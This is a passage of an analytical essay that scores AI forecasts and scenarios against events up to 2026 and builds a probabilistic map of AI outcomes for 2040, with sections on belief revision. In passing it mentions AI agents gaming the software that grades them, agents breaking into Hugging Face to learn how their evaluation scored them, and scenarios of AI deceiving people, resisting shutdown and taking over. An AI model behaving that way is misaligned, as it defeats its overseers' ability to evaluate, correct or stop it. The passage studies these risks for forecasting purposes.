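Half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, so the two sources of progress together multiply effective computing power by ten each year.

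Aschenbrenner's essay has been most accurate about what goes into AI and what AI can do, and least accurate about who gets it. By mid-2026 the best open models, which anyone can download, were about three to six months behind the leading closed ones. Much of the essay's advice is about keeping algorithms and models secret, but secrecy gives only a temporary advantage if a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later. The very best models are still closed, so the prediction holds on a narrow reading. The scorecard uses the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it.

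Two of the scorecard's judgements already need revisiting. It gave the essay no credit for its revenue prediction because AI companies seemed well short of the $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure by July, so the verdict now depends on whether his figure was for one company or several. The scorecard also left the prediction about AI researchers open because nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish without people. METR's findings make that prediction look stronger, but AI that doubles the pace of research alongside human researchers has not yet replaced them.

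### The OECD's four trajectories

A set of scenarios has to be tested differently from a single story. In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four ways AI capabilities could develop, without assigning probabilities to them. Using information up to October 2025, they concluded that the evidence was too weak to dismiss any of the four. The last two columns of the table apply their descriptions to the end of 2026.

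| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Still open? | What would rule it out early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | About as capable as in 2025; does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of help | Not from the 2025 level | Clear gains over 2025, which have happened |
| Progress Slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Yes, if progress soon slows sharply | AI that reliably completes month-long projects |
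| Progress Continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, but still learns poorly on the job | Yes | AI that matches people at nearly all mental work |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work; robots handle complex tasks in many industries | Yes | Almost nothing before 2030, except a halt that holds |

AI is now well beyond its 2025 level. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Companies won't forget how to build such systems. The UK government's revised list of scenarios, from June, no longer includes a stall and now starts with a slowdown.

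Progress could still stop in 2027, at a higher level. The OECD's categories don't handle that case well, because their names describe a rate of progress while their descriptions mostly describe a level of capability. Progress would have "stalled" by name, but what AI could do in 2030 might fit the description of "Progress Slows" or even "Progress Continues".

The same problem affects the top of the range. Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is that capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. The world may therefore have entered "Progress Accelerates" if we judge by the rate of progress, but not if we judge by the level of capability, since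 AI doesn't yet match people across all mental work and robots are a long way behind.

If progress merely continued, AI would exceed the level described in "Progress Continues", at least in software. In April 2026 the best AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with an 80% success rate. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching month-long tasks takes log₂(167/3), or about 5.8, more doublings. Hobbs and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI can do, at a lower success rate, had been doubling every seven months. At that pace AI would reach month-long tasks in the autumn of 2029 and tasks of more than four months by the end of 2030. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo estimated in April, it would reach month-long tasks in early 2028. Because the names no longer match the levels, anyone who borrows these four categories for a map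 should define them by what AI can do in 2030 and ignore the names.

The set also treats capability as more uniform than it has turned out to be. Hobbs and colleagues score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity, vision and handling objects. If each score is a whole number, there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 possible profiles. The paper describes twelve of these, one for each trajectory plus eight variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". The variants help, but AI that solves open mathematical problems and still struggles to learn on the job doesn't fit neatly into any trajectory.

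Events have more plainly contradicted "The Plateau", a scenario from an older set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). In the scenario, AI in 2026 still fumbles basic reasoning, a shortage of data limits progress and American investment stalls. Investment instead grew faster than almost anyone expected. The scenario has one clear hit, AI agents that learn to trick the software that grades them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were mostly trying to find out how their evaluation was scoring them. But this could happen as easily whether AI progress were fast or slow, so it is no evidence for a plateau.

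### Too slow or too fast?

Numerical forecasts give better evidence about the direction of error than stories do. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
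|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
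| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. Respondents' biggest underestimate was of revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was months out of date (the true figure was about $6.4 billion). But many also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. They overestimated public concern.

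Todd, whose scoring found that most groups had expected too little, gives examples from 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions. AI seems to have solved one of them 21 months after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

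Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underrated small gains on hard tests. When AI is improving steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The underestimates are mostly about what AI can do and how much people will pay for it, so they don't justify raising the probability of every dramatic event that might follow from faster progress. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high, and Kokotajlo expected more propaganda and more chip factories than there have been.

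### Why early hits say little about the ending

Events so far test these stories and forecasts on how fast AI improves and what happens in the first few years. The maps of outcomes mostly divide futures by who holds power in the end, whether people survive and how well they live, and almost none of those endpoints has been tested yet. Of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, only AI-Fizzle has clearly become less likely. The other four are consistent with events through the end of 2026.

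"AI 2027" makes the problem unusually easy to see because its two endings share a beginning. Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on their relative odds:

New odds of race to slowdown = old odds × P(evidence if race) / P(evidence if slowdown)

Both endings imply the same events until the story splits, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The AI Futures Project could have scored 100% in every category without learning anything about which ending was more likely.

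People who disagree about the long run can also make equally accurate short-run forecasts. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 and those who expected it later had similar scores after a year of results.

Correct early predictions make a whole scenario more likely, but only up to a limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the early steps had a 40% chance of happening and that the ending had a 10% chance if they did. The whole scenario then had a 4% chance at the start. Once the early steps have happened, it has a 10% chance, and only evidence about the later steps can raise that further. The later steps are also of a different kind. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 essay had to cover the change from text predictors to agents, while "AI 2027" has to cover more changes, including new designs for AI and an intelligence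 explosion. He could predict the early steps by extending trends that were already visible, but no earlier case shows what people or AI systems do once AI has surpassed its makers.

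## Building and revising a map of the AI transition

Since early events reveal so little about the ending, a planner who cares about the ending needs a map that divides endpoints directly. Such a map can be small. The example below is an illustration rather than a forecast, and all its probabilities are invented. It describes the world at the end of 31 December 2040 and asks four questions in order:

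1. Has anyone built AI that can do nearly all cognitive work? If not, the future belongs under "No advanced AI".
2. Can people still correct or remove the leading AI systems? If not, it belongs under "AI beyond correction".
3. Does a small group hold power that nobody else can contest? If so, it belongs under "Rule by a few".
4. Has a catastrophe killed a large share of humanity? If so, it belongs under "Catastrophe". If not, it belongs under "Shared power".

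This gives five cells. The residual cell, "Shared power", contains every outcome that meets none of the other cells' conditions, including a golden age and a muddle much like today's world.

### Thresholds and unclear cases

Each question needs a sharp threshold.

| Question | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI built? | AI systems can do, or could at some point do, at least 95% of the tasks that people did for pay at a computer in 2025, as well as a typical professional and more cheaply |
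| Correctable? | People could shut down or retrain the ten most capable systems within 90 days without causing a famine or the collapse of a large country |
| Small group in power? | Fewer than 1,000 people, acting together, control governments that account for over half of the world's economic output, and no election, court, army or foreign state could remove them within five years |
| Catastrophe? | Some event or chain of events since the start of 2027 killed over a tenth of humanity within five years |

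The first threshold refers to the tasks of 2025 because jobs will change as AI improves. An unreleased system counts, since it could affect the world before the public hears of it.

The clause about famine and collapse is there to account for gradual disempowerment, in which people may still have an off switch long after their economy has come to depend on AI to survive. If the question were only whether a switch exists, the answer would be "yes" even if nobody dared to use it.

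Today's world does not count as "Rule by a few" because the countries where small groups already hold uncontested power together fall below the threshold of half the world's output. The question about catastrophe covers deaths from any cause, so nobody has to decide whether AI caused them.

Three people who had no part in the forecast can judge the cases that are still unclear, using the evidence available by the end of 2042. The answer is "yes" only if at least two of them think the world met the threshold. This rule always gives an answer, but it isn't neutral, because doubt about whether people can correct AI puts a future under "AI beyond correction", while doubt about a small group's power moves it towards "Shared power". Forecasters should know the rule before they give probabilities, because they are predicting what the three judges will decide.

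### Eight stories

Answering the questions for known stories is a quick way to find faults. Several of the stories end before 2040, so their entries in the table are based on the assumption that the last situation they describe continues.

| Story | Cell | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| "The Plateau": AI progress stalls | No advanced AI | AI never reaches the threshold |
| The United States and China lead a lasting halt | No advanced AI | The halt begins before anyone reaches the threshold |
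| "AI 2027", race ending | AI beyond correction | AI systems deceive people, then kill them all |
| Gradual disempowerment, carried to its end | AI beyond correction | Switching the systems off would wreck the economy |
| "AI 2027", slowdown ending | Rule by a few | A committee controls superintelligence |
| An AI-enabled coup whose leader goes on to dominate other countries | Rule by a few | Nobody at home or abroad can remove the leader |
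| Terrorists use an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills everyone | AI beyond correction? | Nobody is left to correct anything |
| "AI 2040": slow progress, then a planned handover to AI | AI beyond correction? | AI systems have the final say over the use of force |

The halt in the table follows *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and ban research towards superintelligence. People would keep the safe AI they already have. If the same treaty began after someone had crossed the 95% threshold, the outcome would instead fall under "Shared power", provided that people could still correct the systems, no small group had taken control and no catastrophe had occurred.

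In the race ending of "AI 2027", Kokotajlo and colleagues describe bioengineered, human-like creatures that sit in offices after everyone is dead and excitedly approve of whatever the AI does. If the map asked whether AI systems act with human approval, someone might count these creatures' approval and classify the ending wrongly. The question about correction avoids this mistake because the creatures couldn't shut anything down.

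The slowdown ending belongs under "Rule by a few" because an oversight committee of ten to twenty executives and officials ends up controlling superintelligence. Its members use their power largely for good, but the threshold measures only how much power they have. If the committee gave up that power before the end of 2040, the ending would belong under "Shared power".

A coup confined to one country would also fall under "Shared power", even if that country were the United States, because the United States produces well under half of the world's output. That is reasonable on a map of the world but unhelpful to an American legislator, who should ask the question about the United States alone.

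### Repairing a bad question

The virus story is in the wrong cell. The AI system did what its users asked, and people could have switched it off at any time until they died. The story falls under "AI beyond correction" only because the people who could have corrected the system were dead. A planner who read that cell's probability as the risk from disobedient AI would overestimate that risk.

A rule for extinction fixes this. If a story ends with nobody alive, the questions about correction and small groups should be answered as of the day before the killing began. The virus story then moves to "Catastrophe". The race ending stays where it is, because people had already lost the ability to correct the AI systems before those systems released their bioweapon.

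*AI 2040* reveals a deeper fault. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that superintelligence takes perhaps a decade to arrive instead of a year. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes the steps. The two governments move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, then raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use it to work out how to make AI trustworthy. Around 2040, once they are very sure of the result, they give AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while presidents and parliaments continue to make ordinary policy.

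On a map of 2036, this story would go under "Shared power". By the end of 2040, AI systems that control the use of force could probably refuse to be switched off, so a careful judge would put the story under "AI beyond correction". The future that the AI Futures Project recommends would then share a cell with the future in which AI kills everyone.

Asking whether people handed over power willingly wouldn't repair the map, because it doesn't separate the two stories. In the race ending of "AI 2027", people also willingly give AI systems more and more authority, because the systems seem trustworthy. Besides, willingness is part of the pathway, and this map isn't meant to divide pathways.

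A better question is whether, in 2040, the governments of most of the world's people can still pass ordinary laws against the AI systems' advice and have them carried out. This splits "AI beyond correction" into two parts. "AI guardianship", where the answer is yes, includes the handover in "AI 2040". "Loss of control" includes the race ending, and gradual disempowerment once governments can no longer change course.

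Because the map describes a fixed date, the new question can't separate well-meaning AI systems from hostile ones that are waiting to act. A hostile system might let governments do as they liked in 2040 and turn on them in 2045. The probability of "AI guardianship" is therefore not the probability that AI is safe.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a forecaster gives these conditional probabilities:

- Someone builds advanced AI by the end of 2040: 75%.
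- If so, people can still correct it: 80%.
- If so, a small group holds uncontested power: 20%.
- If not, a catastrophe has killed over a tenth of humanity: 5%.

Multiplying along each branch gives the five cells:

| Cell | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 25% | 25% |
| AI beyond correction | 75% × 20% | 15% |
| Rule by a few | 75% × 80% × 20% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 75% × 80% × 80% × 5% | 2.4% |
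| Shared power | 75% × 80% × 80% × 95% | 45.6% |
| Total | | 100% |

Adding up the cells checks only the arithmetic, because any four answers between 0% and 100% produce cells that total 100%, however unreasonable the answers are.

### What the map hides

The 2.4% for "Catastrophe" is only part of the chance that over a tenth of humanity dies. Mass death is the last of the map's four questions, so the figure leaves out mass deaths in futures already placed in an earlier cell. If a nuclear war killed everyone in 2034, before anyone had built advanced AI, that future would fall under "No advanced AI", along with the plateau and the peaceful halt.

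To find the total, the forecaster has to estimate the chance of mass death within each cell:

| Cell | Probability | Chance of mass death within the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 25% | 4% | 1.0% |
| AI beyond correction | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Rule by a few | 12% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Catastrophe | 2.4% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Shared power | 45.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.6% |

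The total is more than four times the figure for "Catastrophe". A health ministry or relief agency should put the question about mass death first, since it has to plan for such deaths.

The map also doesn't show how long each state of affairs will last. A halt in force on the last day of 2040 counts as "No advanced AI" even if it collapses a week later. *Introducing Plan A* gives reasons to expect a long halt to be fragile. Arms-control treaties have tended to break down or expire, and the agreement the paper describes would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a cheating government could use to develop dangerous AI over a decade or more. Meanwhile, risk would keep accumulating from dangers that AI might have helped prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The invented 4% in the first row would therefore need to be higher on a map of 2080.

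### Adding the speed of progress

The five cells don't distinguish fast progress from slow. To add that background condition, the map-maker could call progress fast if the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles at least every six months, on average, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Any other future counts as slow. With a 40% chance of fast progress, the grid might look like this:

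| | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 4% | 21% | 25% |
| AI beyond correction | 10.8% | 4.2% | 15% |
| Rule by a few | 8.4% | 3.6% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Shared power | 15.6% | 30% | 45.6% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

If progress is fast, the chance of "AI beyond correction" is 10.8/40, or 27%. If it is slow, the chance is 4.2/60, or 7%.

Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that would keep AI correctable but would not be ready until 2033, which is too late if progress is fast. On the five-cell map, the safeguard seems to address a 15% risk. The grid, which also separates fast from slow progress, shows that the safeguard can help with at most 4.2 of those 15 percentage points, so the government also needs something it can finish sooner. If the risk were 15% at either speed and the safeguard would be ready in time for both, the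 extra column for speed would double the number of cells without changing the decision.

Kokotajlo's estimates suggest that conditions matter a great deal. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows the plan in "AI 2040". Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people. The difference between these estimates doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because they are for different events and the plan also includes inspections and open research. A forecaster should likewise be careful with the 27% and the 7%, because progress slowed by technical difficulty may be less safe than progress that governments slow on purpose.

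### When someone notices a new possibility

Sooner or later somebody will think of a future that the forecaster hadn't considered. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes two ways this can happen. In its example, a person expects the local cinema to be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. *Refinement* splits the existing possibilities, as when the person realizes that the dialogue might be easy or hard. *Expansion* adds a possibility that the list had left out, as when the person realizes that the film might be a drama.

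On a map made with yes-or-no questions, every new possibility belongs in an existing cell, so adding it requires only refinement. For example, to add the planned handover to AI, the forecaster can split the 15% for "AI beyond correction" into 12% for "Loss of control" and 3% for "AI guardianship" without changing anything else.

That is right only if the forecaster had such handovers in mind when giving the 15%. Someone who was picturing hostile AI may have assumed that a peaceful handover, with everyone alive and well, belonged under "Shared power". In that case, the 3% has to move from "Shared power", which falls to 42.6%, to "AI beyond correction", which rises to 18%. The figures change because the forecaster had been counting some futures in the wrong cell, not because they changed their mind about how likely any particular future is.

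A list of named stories may need to be expanded. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover 20%, world dictatorship 10%, broad prosperity 50% and a fizzle 20%, with no residual cell. The forecaster then reads about gradual disempowerment and decides that it deserves 10%. The four existing probabilities already add up to 100%, so the 10% has to come from them.

The best-known rule for this comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities that turn out to be false and keeps the ratios among the rest. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios when a possibility is added. For any two old possibilities A and B:

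new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

If the new possibility gets probability q, each old probability is multiplied by 1 − q. Here q is 10%, so the old probabilities become 18%, 9%, 45% and 18%. They add up to 90%, and prosperity is still two and a half times as likely as a fizzle.

The rule doesn't determine q. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the forecaster still has to choose a value for q.

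### Using the residual cell

If a list has a residual cell, a new story can take its probability from that cell. Suppose the forecaster had started with 18%, 9%, 45% and 18% for the four stories and 10% for "none of the above". If 6% then seems right for gradual disempowerment, the residual can fall to 4% and the four stories can keep their probabilities.

If it seems to deserve 15%, the residual is too small. It also shouldn't fall to zero, because a forecaster who has just missed one possibility has probably missed others. The forecaster might leave 5% in the residual, which leaves 80% for the four old stories. Keeping their ratios means multiplying each by 80/90:

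| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 18% | 16% |
| World dictatorship | 9% | 8% |
| Broad prosperity | 45% | 40% |
| Fizzle | 18% | 16% |
| Gradual disempowerment | | 15% |
| None of the above | 10% | 5% |

Philosophers disagree about whether a residual cell makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can have a clear idea of "everything else" when they can't describe what is in it. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends such catch-all propositions and argues that becoming aware of something new always consists in dividing possibilities more finely. The doubt is less serious when the named cells have sharp thresholds, because anyone could tell in 2040 that the world met none of the conditions, without having imagined that world beforehand. It is still a strong objection to assigning the cell a probability, since it is hard to weigh futures that one can't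 describe.

It may still be possible to estimate how likely a surprise is. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. An engineer may assign a low probability to surprises from a familiar type of bridge and a much higher one to surprises from a new type of reactor. By that standard, the residual in a map of the AI transition should get a substantial probability.

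### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism can't be a general rule, because a new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that your partner and best friend may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are just good friends, because what you saw has an innocent explanation.

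Gradual disempowerment could have a similar effect on the forecaster's original list. Suppose the forecaster gave broad prosperity 50% because AI was obedient and companies were booming. The early years of gradual disempowerment would look much the same, so this evidence no longer supports prosperity so clearly. A fizzle would look quite different. The forecaster can therefore rationally take the whole 10% for gradual disempowerment from prosperity, which leaves prosperity at 40% and only twice as likely as a fizzle.

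The same objection applies to refinement. In the cinema example, you realize that the dialogue might be easy or hard, and that the simple-minded owner would prefer it easy. You associate easy dialogue with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before.

Suppose the forecaster with the five-cell map had never considered a verified slowdown by the United States and China. "AI 2040" gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. The forecaster settles on 15% for such a deal and estimates each cell's probability if it happens. The original figures now apply to a world without a deal, so each cell's new probability is 85% of its old figure plus 15% of its figure with a deal.

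| Cell | Without a deal | With a deal | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 25% | 30% | 25.75% |
| AI beyond correction | 15% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Rule by a few | 12% | 3% | 10.65% |
| Catastrophe | 2.4% | 2% | 2.34% |
| Shared power | 45.6% | 60% | 47.76% |

"Shared power" has gone from about 3.0 to about 3.5 times as likely as "AI beyond correction". Keeping the ratio at 3.0, as reverse Bayesianism requires, would have meant ignoring the deal's purpose.

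Defenders of the rule can answer that the forecaster first became aware of the deal, which left the ratios unchanged, and then learned something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial because nothing new happens between the two steps. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. The forecaster first works out how the set of possibilities has changed, then extends their beliefs to the new set. This order suits a map-maker, who should redraw the cells before changing the probabilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have also generalized the original theory to allow for discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

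Even Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay the same when the new one has no bearing on how they compare. A forecaster can check this one pair at a time. If the new possibility changes how likely takeover seems relative to dictatorship, both need new estimates. Otherwise, scaling both down by the same factor is quick and reasonable.

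### Signs that a map needs rebuilding

The clearest sign that the map needs revising is that one of its questions has been answered. Once somebody has built AI that can do 95% of desk work, the probability of "No advanced AI" falls to zero. Dividing the other four cells' probabilities by their 75% total gives 20%, 16%, 3.2% and 60.8%. These figures are correct if the news doesn't otherwise affect the remaining questions, but the map now has one question fewer, and "Shared power" holds 60.8% of the probability. It is time to split that cell, perhaps by whether most people can vote their government out or by whether they have become richer or poorer.

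A more gradual sign is that the judges disagree more often. If two people agreed on how to sort nine of ten stories a year ago and agree on only six of ten new ones, the world has probably changed in a way the thresholds don't capture. Frequent use of the rule for unclear cases points to the same problem. So does a new story that is grouped with futures it has little in common with, as "AI 2040" was.

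Some thresholds also go out of date. By 2035, hardly anyone may remember what people did at a computer in 2025, and the ten most capable AI systems may be ten copies of one system.

The planner's needs can change too. If every plan under discussion would work equally well under "Rule by a few" and "AI beyond correction", the planner can merge those cells until someone proposes a plan that would work better under one than the other. And a map of 2040 is of little use in 2038 to someone choosing a policy that will take ten years to have an effect.

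Whoever redraws the map should keep the old version, with its date and probabilities, and record how the old cells correspond to the new ones. Otherwise, a reader who sees "AI beyond correction" rise from 15% to 18% can't tell whether the forecaster has become more worried or has only moved the planned handovers into that cell.
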